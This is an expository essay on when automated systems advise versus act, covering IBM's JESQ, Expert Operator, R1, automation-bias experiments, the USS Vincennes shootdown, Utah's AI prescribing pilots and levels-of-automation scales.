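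JESQ was meant to keep at least 25 per cent of the queue space free, a target much like a set point. As free space fell, it moved through five modes (normal, watch, poke, solve and panic), each of which allowed different remedies. Watch mode covered 20 to 24 per cent and poke mode 15 to 19, but JESQ returned from poke to watch only when free space reached 22 per cent. Like a thermostat's differential gap, this kept JESQ from repeatedly raising and lowering the printer's limit when free space hovered between 18 and 20 per cent.

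### One command, with and without approval

In Klein's demonstration, free space fell from 72 per cent to 3 per cent between two readings. JESQ's first remedy was to take the main processor offline so that no new jobs could start and add to the queue.

In advisory mode, the system proposed a remedy in a line on the operator's console. The operator could open a second screen that described the situation, gave the reason for the remedy and showed the exact command. The operator then answered with one of three keys. U-DO ("you do") let the system issue the command, I-DID reported that the operator had issued it, and NO-DO rejected the proposal.

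In authorised mode, JESQ sent the command immediately, and the same line on the console became a report of what it had done. The rule, explanation and command did not differ between the modes. But if the operator was busy elsewhere, the processor kept starting jobs in advisory mode and stopped in authorised mode.

The table follows the rest of the demonstration.

| Free space | Step | Advisory mode | Authorised mode |
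|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Take the main processor offline | Operator approves | JESQ acts |
| 3% | Find out why a printer is offline | Operator acts | Operator acts |
| 3% | Raise the printer's limit from 30,000 lines to 99,999 | Operator approves | JESQ acts |
| 3% | Start the program that copies jobs to tape | Operator approves | JESQ acts |
| 8% | Put the main processor back online | Operator approves | JESQ acts |
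| 8% | Copy a user's million-line file to tape | Operator approves | JESQ acts |
| Normal | Decide whether to put the file back | Operator acts | Operator acts |

Operators carried out some steps themselves in both modes. JESQ could have switched the printer on, but that would have been dangerous if someone was changing the paper. It could not mount a tape. It could have copied the file back from tape, but the file might have filled the queue again and started an endless cycle. Operators usually phoned the owner to ask whether the file mattered, which JESQ's readings could not show.

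The file's owner had less say than the operator. At 8 per cent, JESQ sent the owner a message asking them to remove the file, and copied the file to tape if it was still there ten minutes later. The owner could remove the file before then but could not choose to leave it there. At 3 per cent, JESQ would have copied the file without warning.

Most of these commands were easy to reverse. JESQ recorded the settings it changed and restored them after the shortage. Because operators could issue the same commands, JESQ left alone any settings they had changed. For example, if an operator had taken the processor offline for maintenance, JESQ would not put it back online.

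### Authorising one kind of command at a time

The part of YES/MVS that ran the operator's display consulted tables showing which commands the system could issue by itself and which it could only recommend. Staff at an installation could therefore test one kind of command as advice, certify it for automatic use once they trusted it, and keep approving the others themselves. Refinery engineers could hand over set points in a similar way, but the YES/MVS tables worked at the level of individual commands.

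Operators could also switch the system back to giving advice. At Yorktown, JESQ gave advice during the day and had full authority at night. IBM may have been willing to do this because fewer people used the computer at night, so a mistake would have inconvenienced fewer of them.

The operators had more reason than MYCIN's doctors to see the program as a threat, since Klein considered it a realistic danger to their jobs. They still helped to build it. According to Klein, their interest in having IBM use their personal remedies throughout the company outweighed their fear that their skills would lose value, partly because they trusted IBM to retrain them. Klein was an IBM project member and wrote the program, so this account of their feelings is not independent.

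### When advice goes stale

JESQ could produce recommendations faster than an operator could carry them out. Klein found that some had expired by the time anyone acted on them. Several recommendations about the same printer could also build up on the screen, leaving the operator unsure which one still applied.

Suppose JESQ recommends raising a printer's limit because only 200 lines of small jobs are left to print, but the operator is mounting a tape and answers five minutes later. JESQ takes a reading every 50 seconds, so it has taken six more by then. Dozens of small jobs may have arrived, and a 40,000-line job would now hold them all up. The advice was correct when it appeared, but an operator who accepted it without rechecking the queue would then be making the wrong decision.

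Issuing commands automatically removes the time an operator takes to notice the screen, read it and press a key. Some delay remains, because a printer's status can change just after JESQ reads it, and a command may wait behind others. If a command arrives too late, JESQ can respond to the next reading.

Stale advice also made it harder to use advisory mode as a trial for authorised mode. If an operator ignored a recommendation, Klein couldn't tell whether the recommendation was wrong or the operator was busy. Operators sometimes objected to JESQ's remedy only because they would have used a different one. Testers had to limit how much advice the system gave, although handling a large volume of queries and commands was one of its main advantages. A program could therefore look worse as an adviser than it would be acting by itself, and the trial could miss faults that appeared only when the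 program issued commands at full speed.

One such fault was that the same rule could fire too many times if several replies arrived together. Klein thought this did little harm, because a redundant command usually just failed. That is a good reason to let a program raise a printer's limit by itself, but it wouldn't apply to a pump that gave a patient another dose each time the command was repeated.

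Klein tested JESQ on the real mainframe by filling the queue with different kinds of job and disabling important devices, mostly outside normal working hours. Most of the actions in its rules worked as the operators watching the tests expected, and the operations staff responded favourably. Klein had not collected enough data for a formal evaluation, so these results can't establish how often operators would have been right to overrule it.

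JESQ also didn't record whether it had tried all its remedies, so it couldn't call for help when they ran out. This weakness matters more in authorised mode, because an operator who no longer approves each step is less likely to notice that none of them is working. YES/MVS did monitor its connection to the mainframe and report a failure. Without that report, operators might have kept relying on it, as the crew of the Eastern L-1011 did with their autopilot. YES/MVS also ran separately from the mainframe it controlled, so that a fault in the mainframe would not stop it.

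### Expert Operator at General Motors

General Motors Research Laboratories in Warren, Michigan, ran several MVS systems, which sent more than 60,000 console messages a day, or one every 1.4 seconds. Its staff had already written short programs that each responded to a particular message. The programs saved the operators a lot of work, but were much less useful when a problem took several steps to solve or depended on what the other systems were doing.

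The laboratories therefore worked with IBM on a new expert system, Expert Operator, based on a second version of YES/MVS. In the original, the rules for each kind of problem sent their own queries and commands, so two sets of rules could work against each other. Expert Operator kept one shared description of all the equipment and sent every query and command through the part of the program that maintained that description (Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues, *Expert Operator*, 1989).

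When Expert Operator detected a problem, it listed the possible solutions and compared three ratings for each: how severe a problem it suited, how effective it was likely to be, and how much it would disrupt the system. It chose the solution with the highest severity rating, breaking ties first by greater effectiveness and then by less disruption. For example, if ending a few runaway jobs and refusing all new work had the same severity and effectiveness ratings, it would end the runaway jobs because that was less disruptive. But if refusing new work were rated even slightly more effective, it would choose that, however much more disruption it caused. The ratings could change while the program was running, but someone still had to set them sensibly.

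Staff could set Expert Operator to advisory or active mode for each kind of problem. In advisory mode, the program grouped the commands for a solution into one suggestion, so the operator didn't have to judge each command separately. The operator could type EXPLAIN and the suggestion's number to see a short description of the problem and the proposed remedy. In active mode, the program issued the commands itself and gave explanations only on request.

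Before a job could run, a program called the converter-interpreter had to read its instructions. It normally did this so fast that no queue formed, but one locked file could hold up many jobs. In production, Expert Operator checked the queue every three minutes and removed any job that had been there for more than a minute. If it measured a job's age only at these checks, a stuck job stayed in the queue for between one and four minutes, which left little time for anyone to intervene.

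The other example concerned small utility jobs that resubmitted themselves, perhaps once an hour. A programming error could make a job resubmit itself as fast as possible and flood the system. Expert Operator monitored the number of such jobs and, if it became abnormally high, identified the repeating ones and stopped them. Waiting a few minutes for approval would have let the faulty job make many more copies.

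Staff began using the rules in production, in advisory mode, almost as soon as they had written them. Full active use followed within a few months of the first rules. By 1989 all but the newest rules for solving problems ran in active mode, and Expert Operator ran unattended at weekends and during other off-shift periods. Rules still in advisory mode would have had no effect during those periods, because nobody was there to read the suggestions.

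Chekaluk and colleagues reported that the program made the computers more reliable and available, and reduced the demands on operators. They gave no measurements and acknowledged that the benefits of such a program are often hard to measure. The decision to leave the program unattended is better evidence that General Motors trusted it, but doesn't show how many problems the program solved or how many jobs it stopped by mistake.

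The figures for development effort are firmer. The first YES/MVS took about 15 person-years. Expert Operator had roughly 40 per cent as much function, so at the same rate it would have taken six person-years. The General Motors work took about one and a half people 15 months, or 1.9 person-years. This is less than a third of that estimate, but it doesn't include all of IBM's work on the parts that General Motors reused.

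Automating mainframe operations later became a commercial business. Broadcom, which sells software that responds automatically to system events, says that no number of people could keep up with every event in a large data centre. Broadcom has a commercial interest in this claim, but the 60,000 daily messages at General Motors in the 1980s make it plausible.

### R1: plans that people checked and built

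R1, later called XCON, was in business use before YES/MVS, and its output always went to people. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components, which had to fit together in the right cabinets with the right cables. R1 read the customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams of how to arrange everything.

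Like JESQ, R1 worked forwards without consulting anyone. At each step it compared its rules with the order and the partly finished plan, and applied one that matched. A plan took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. The rules contained enough knowledge to choose the next component correctly, so R1 rarely had to search through alternatives.

According to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), Digital began using R1 regularly in its factories in January 1980. The employee who had previously drawn up VAX configurations became R1's "supervisor". The supervisor checked each set of diagrams and gave the correct ones to the technicians who assembled the machines. R1 was an advisory system because its supervisor could reject any plan before anyone built from it.

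Digital first tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours examining the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or 58 hours in all. They found 12 mistakes, all but two of which concerned details too fine for human configurers to work out in advance. R1 averaged about two and a half minutes of computer time per order, so checking a plan this carefully took far longer than producing it.

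Supervisors reported many more problems in use. Between May and December 1980, they sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. This is not quite the rate at which they overruled R1, because the reports fell fairly evenly into five groups:

| Cause of the report | Approximate share of all orders |
|---|---|
| Wrong description of a component | 8% |
| Wrong rule | 8% |
| Missing rule | 8% |
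| Mistake in the information given to R1 | 8% |
| Supervisor was mistaken and the plan had no fault | 8% |

On these figures, R1's rules or component data were at fault in about 24 per cent of orders, and the supervisor was wrong to object in about 8 per cent. The numbers are rough, since McDermott gave only the total and the fairly even split, and they leave out any mistakes the supervisors missed. Many people at Digital were disappointed, because they had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon after the test. McDermott's explanation was that the test's 50 orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations customers could ask for.

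The reports from R1's supervisor stopped bad plans from reaching the technicians. Digital's engineers also used them to correct the component data and the rules, which led to about 100 new rules by the end of 1980. A useful report could therefore prevent the same mistake in later orders, whereas an operator who pressed NO-DO could prevent only one unsuitable command.

The factory sometimes couldn't use R1's output even when R1 worked as designed. About 20 per cent of orders were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, but it couldn't determine whether the customer wanted them. The factory's practice was to build what it could from the original order while asking whether the customer wanted the missing parts or had meant the leftover ones as spares. The factory's complaint surprised McDermott, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building R1. The solution was a second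 plan that left out any component whose required parts were missing.

R1 became more accurate as it gained rules. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, says that by 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The page doesn't explain how the accuracy or savings were measured.

Digital had less reason than a computer centre to remove human review. Technicians had to assemble the machines by hand whether or not a supervisor approved the plans, and an order did not change every few seconds while it waited for a check. Correcting a mistake in the plans also cost less than correcting one in a finished machine.

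American Express's Authorizer's Assistant was also advisory. It recommended whether to approve a cardholder's purchase, and credit authorisers could accept or reject the recommendation. Because a customer was often waiting at the till, they had less time to decide than R1's supervisor, who could set a doubtful plan aside and ask an engineer about it.

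## Does a person's approval keep a system advisory?

The Authorizer's Assistant was formally advisory, because American Express's authorisers made the final decision on every purchase. But an authoriser who accepted every recommendation would produce the same results as a program acting by itself, though more slowly. The European Court of Justice later considered this problem in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

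It matters how many of the machine's mistakes the person stops. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 50, but also rejects 38 of the 950 good ones, lets 20 mistakes through and adds 38 new ones. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of this, because a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of cases may have rejected all 50 bad recommendations or 50 good ones. To find out, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, for instance by adding known mistakes to the real cases.

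### What a reviewer needs

To catch mistakes, a reviewer needs time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

A reviewer needs enough time for each case, including time to look things up. A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. An operator approving SCOOT's changes to traffic signals would have had less than two seconds. Norbert Wiener had a similar worry about machines that work faster than people can judge them.

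Information is independent if it could be right when the machine is wrong. If a heating controller proposes shutting down an overheating boiler, a caretaker who checks the controller's own thermometer can confirm the reading, but not that the boiler is actually that hot. Similarly, a second approver who has heard only the first approver's account adds little protection against error.

A person competent to approve a system's advice knows both the subject and where the system tends to go wrong. As with MYCIN, the people who most need the advice may be the least able to judge it.

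A reject button doesn't by itself give a reviewer freedom to refuse. If a refusal requires a written justification and an approval doesn't, or if a manager counts refusals as delays, the reviewer has a reason to approve. The reviewer also needs an alternative, because an operator who can reject a program's remedy but has no other remedy will probably accept it.

### Technicians who followed and technicians who took part

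In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987), Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians of varying experience as they used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program ran the diagnosis, giving the technician instructions on what to measure or observe and eventually recommending a repair. Its design limited the technician to gathering and entering data, then accepting or rejecting the result.

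The repairs often departed from this plan. Some instructions left out details that the technician had to fill in, some faults lay outside the program's knowledge, and technicians sometimes made mistakes they had to recover from. Technicians who passively carried out each instruction fared worse, because they could follow the program a long way in the wrong direction. The more active technicians formed their own ideas about the fault, considered why the program requested a particular measurement, and noticed when its questions stopped making sense.

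Suppose a technician tests the wrong terminal and enters "0 volts". The program diagnoses a dead power supply and recommends replacing it. A passive technician replaces the supply, but an active one remembers that a lamp on the same supply was lit and measures again.

The technicians settled into these ways of working on their own, so the active ones may have been better at the job to begin with. Even so, the result fits the idea that someone who has worked on a problem from the start is better placed to approve the answer than someone who sees it only at the end. Roth and colleagues wanted designers to build programs that helped technicians solve a problem, instead of programs that used them only to make observations and carry out instructions.

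### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something abnormal happens, which is often the hardest part of the job.

The operator gets worse at that part without practice. Someone who controls a process every day learns to make a few small adjustments and wait. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves largely by changing something and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that process operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a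 feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that time to prepare.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so the early systems relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might require the most training, since their operators would get the least practice. Remedies included having operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift and using simulators. Wiener and Curry had raised a similar worry about pilots.

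If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, the operator who approves its decisions can't check each one by repeating the work. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge thought that an operator who had to follow the decisions in detail would need a computer whose methods and speed a person could follow, even if these were not technically the best.

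Bainbridge's paper drew on existing research into operators and did not measure how quickly skills fade. The argument is also weaker for approvers who still get plenty of practice, such as a doctor who spends an hour a day reviewing a program's prescriptions and the rest of the day writing prescriptions.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers later measured this by giving people advice they knew to be wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulation. Some students also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the aid was occasionally wrong. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When it wrongly prompted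 students to act, they did so about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

These were students with little at stake, but specialists can make the same error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted breast X-rays into standard categories after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

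| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right but a great deal when it was wrong, which is good evidence that an approver's competence matters. Still, even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so accuracy may have been lower on those 12 images partly because they were harder.

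A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had a better comparison. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors shown errors scored about 62 per cent on the other three.

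All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore its advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the training helped, but the training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

### USS *Vincennes*

People in these experiments followed a machine that was wrong. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the mistake themselves, even though the ship's computers had the correct data. While fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

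The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connected radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could track an aircraft, but the crew had to identify its type. Investigators later recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew had reported and remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the differences in detail.

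| | Aegis data | Reports and recollections of some of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height just before firing | About 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 fighter |

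The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was both a civil and a military airfield. When the operator who identified aircraft selected the Airbus, his equipment began monitoring the area around the airfield for signals. He had to move the monitored area by hand, and it stayed around the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus had moved away. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on one of the large displays. From then on, anyone who looked at the display saw a colleague's guess alongside the radar data.

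Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. The officers' main source was a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and a falling height whenever the voice circuit was free, and who was yelling by the end. His own console would have shown the height rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. Investigators also thought he might have confused height with range, which was falling.

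Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and much of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. The general who reviewed the investigation estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

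The task force commander also approved the attack. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the crew of the *Vincennes* told the commander that it was an F-14 and that Rogers intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first, and the warnings went unanswered. The commander had no time to verify the identification, so this second approval depended on the same mistake as the first.

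For a while, Rogers did use his freedom to refuse. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. At about ten miles, after hearing that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, he turned the firing key.

Aegis also required the crew to authorise each step. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because the air-warfare coordinator kept pressing "engage" without first choosing a weapon, as the sequence required. These safeguards controlled who pressed which buttons and in what order, but they didn't check the target.

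The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the voice reports against the height on his own console at any time. He trusted the reports, later testifying that he had "no reason to doubt them", and Rogers trusted him. The large displays that the commanders watched made this more likely, because they could not show height as it changed.

The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Among its reviewers, the general thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive by itself. A fully automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Under standing orders, the crew classed any unidentified aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, and a program that fired at every assumed enemy that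 ignored warnings and kept approaching would have fired at this one.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaked findings, that the crew had been blamed. Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but found nobody culpable, and he recommended changes to the displays, including a sign showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes more of the error to the computer. By this account, Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, after Aegis had changed the number to 4131 and given the old one to a US Navy jet. The reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots correctly described the jet, not the aircraft Rogers meant.

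The official investigation gives some support to the later account. It records that an operator briefly selected track 4474 when that number belonged to an aircraft about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. It ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that is a different fault from reusing an old number. If the later account is right, Rogers received a misleading answer even though the data were correct. Either way, automation was not solely to blame, because several people could have caught the error by reading a console.

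### People do catch errors

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, tracked the same airliner and saw it climbing. Two of the crew thought it was an Iranian civil flight. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its heading and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command adds that he thought it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced Aegis system, had better information.

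Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, told his superiors that a missile warning was a false alarm, David Hoffman reported in the Washington Post in 1999. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and imperfect, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

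Petrov had only minutes, not much more time than Rogers, but he had a separate source of information and knew the machine's weaknesses. Rejecting the warning still carried some risk for him, and he later received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

The experiments also provide some evidence for this side. In the Pakistani trial, the misled doctors still got most of their answers right. Skitka's students rejected wrong instructions about a third of the time, and the very experienced radiologists resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. If a program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches 45 per cent of the mistakes reduces the error rate to 2.75 per cent. That reduction is useful as long as the designers of the rest of the system don't assume that the reviewer catches every mistake.

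### Approval, review and sampling in Utah

Utah's experiments with AI prescribing let a program start as an advisory system and become an executive one. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and human clinicians handle anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three stages.

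| Stage | What physicians do | If no physician does anything |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, for at least four weeks | Two independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | The patient gets no prescription |
| Up to 500 patients, for at least eight weeks | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The patient gets the prescription |
| After that | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | The patient gets the prescription |

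The system is advisory in the first stage but not in the second, where a physician still sees every case, but by then a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week. This later review works like feedback in a control loop, correcting a mistake after it has had some effect. That is reasonable for acne creams, whose effects are mostly mild and reversible, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug that could do serious harm in one dose.

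Sampling protects individual patients even less. Suppose the system writes 500 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A wrong prescription that causes no side effect or escalation has a one in ten chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the five is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

Over six months, with 30 wrong prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them rises to about 96 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal a persistent fault in the program if the physician recognises it, but most of the affected patients will already have received the wrong treatment.

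Nolla can move to the next stage only with 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. People approve the program's wider authority after watching it give advice, as with IBM's certification of commands for YES/MVS. But 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If the system seriously harmed three patients in every 100, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100.

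Utah set stricter conditions for another company, Legion, whose system renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must approve Legion's first 250 requests and review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate of agreement must exceed 98 per cent in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second. Nolla's system has more discretion because it starts new treatment, yet its trial is smaller and its threshold is lower. The best justification is that acne creams are less dangerous than Legion's drugs. Legion's system must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

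A third pilot, run by the company Doctronic, has produced some results. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and the pilot also has 250 patients in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the system recommended. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

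These physicians did not approve everything automatically. But in about two-thirds of the cases where the first physician withheld approval, the second agreed with the AI, so many of the objections may have been unnecessary. The remaining 3 per cent are the most likely to have been real mistakes. The sample was small, and the figures came from physicians' own reports.

Agreement is also a weak measure of whether the AI is right. Nolla's two physicians review each case independently of each other, but both review a prescription the AI has already written. If they tend to accept its suggestions, as the radiologists did, a mediocre program could reach 95 per cent agreement, and it would qualify to work without them sooner the more they deferred to it. A better test would have physicians write their own prescriptions from the same photographs and answers before seeing the AI's, much as the specialists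 in the MYCIN study judged treatments without knowing who had chosen them.

The state also has to be able to refuse. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to how late it had learned of the Doctronic agreement. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The head of the state's AI office told KSL that members of the board had helped develop the acne pilot. His office receives monthly reports on how many patients Nolla has treated and any outcomes observed, but the company supplies the reports.

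Nolla has its own reason to want honest reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. That applies in all three stages, so the terms can't disclaim liability on the grounds that a physician approved the output.

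## Tests for when a machine has made a decision

In the third stage of Nolla's trial in Utah, no physician sees most of the prescriptions, and few people would deny that the program decides which acne cream each patient gets. In the first stage, two physicians approve every prescription, but if they almost always agree with the program, it isn't obvious who has decided. Between 1960 and 1979, engineers, computer scientists, a philosopher and the French parliament, among others, proposed tests that bear on this question. The tests often give different results for the same system.

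### Ten levels of authority

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how a person on the surface and a computer could share control of an undersea robot arm. Nobody could yet build a robot to do this work alone, so they set out the ways of dividing a decision between the person and the computer. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

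Their table had ten levels. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues, who included Sheridan, published a shorter version, which most later writers have used.

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
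| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Much the same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The person has a limited time to veto the action |
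| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | Much the same |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Much the same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | Much the same |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

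A system is advisory up to level 5, where it acts only with a person's approval, and executive from level 6. IBM's queue-space program JESQ fits the original levels well. It worked at level 5 when the operator pressed U-DO, and at level 4 when the operator issued the command personally and pressed I-DID. In authorised mode it worked at level 7, acting and then reporting what it had done.

The rewording also changed which systems fit each level. Under the 1978 version, an engineer who worked out signal timings by hand and loaded them into Toronto's computer was at level 1. This arrangement fits no level in the 2000 version, because the computer does help, by changing the lights. At level 6, the "plenty of time" an operator had to object became a "restricted time". A program that gives an operator two seconds to object therefore reaches level 6 only in the later version, although it differs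 little in practice from a program that just acts.

The scale still influences how organisations judge how advanced an artificial agent is, according to *Human control of AI systems*. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the 2000 version to programs that share the work of analysing data with a person. It found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being the one at which the program acts and then informs the user. Sheridan, writing for the aviation safety site SKYbrary, placed the decision aids then being introduced for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5.

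### Several questions on one scale

From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same job and only its reporting changes. A traffic computer that printed a record of every change would rank below one that printed it on request, though both had equal control over the lights. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that the scale mixes reasoning, decisions and actions. The 1978 table was built from separate elements, such as getting options, selecting one, approving it, starting it and telling someone, but the familiar short version does not show them separately.

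Johnson and colleagues also doubted that a higher level always gives the machine more power. Suppose 40 drugs would treat an infection and a program shows the doctor three. The doctor makes the final choice, but the program has ruled out 37 drugs. If the doctor has no other way to learn about those, the program may have had more influence than one that recommends a single drug to a specialist who knows all 40. The 2000 scale nevertheless puts the first program at level 3 and the second at level 4.

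The level also depends on the size of the task being considered. The table's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A thermostat can switch on a heater without help, but it does very little of the work of running a house. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.

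Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by separately rating their four functions, which range from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Conflict alert, the alarm for air traffic controllers, compared tens of thousands of pairs of aircraft but never proposed a manoeuvre. The 1978 scale therefore puts it at level 1, if it fits the scale at all. On the separate scales, it rates high for analysis and at the bottom for choice and action.

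*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) presents another ten-level scheme, which divides monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it between person and computer. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates and selects the options and the computer implements the choice. In a "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the person selects one, and the computer implements it.

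They tested the scheme on 30 students, who had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy. The students removed considerably more boxes when the computer helped to carry out their choices than when they did everything by hand, but fewer when it also helped to generate strategies. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference. Thirty students are too few to rule out a modest difference, and a wrong choice in a game has no serious consequences. Still, if performance is much the same whoever selects, it can't be used to decide who should have the authority to select.

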